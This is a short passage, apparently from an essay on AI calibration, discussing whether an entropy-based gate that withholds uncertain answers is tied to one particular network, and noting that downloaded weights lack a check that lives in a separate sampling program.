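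It also matters whether the program is tied to this particular network. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, the model that samples the continuations need not be the one that wrote the reasoning. If the two differ, the entropy measures one model's uncertainty about another's unfinished reasoning. Researchers could test whether a gate is tied to its network by replacing that network with another of equal skill. If the gate misjudged which answers to block until it had relearned its threshold, it had learned something specific to the first network, as Proust expects of a subject that calibrates itself. If it worked just as well straight away, it would be closer to a general check that can be applied to any network's answers.

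For a developer, the boundary between the network and the sampling program determines what a claim about "the model" covers. A hospital might correctly find that its system rarely answers when it is unsure. But someone who downloaded the same network without the sampling program would get its answers without that check. If training had built the uncertainty signal into the weights, the download would include it.
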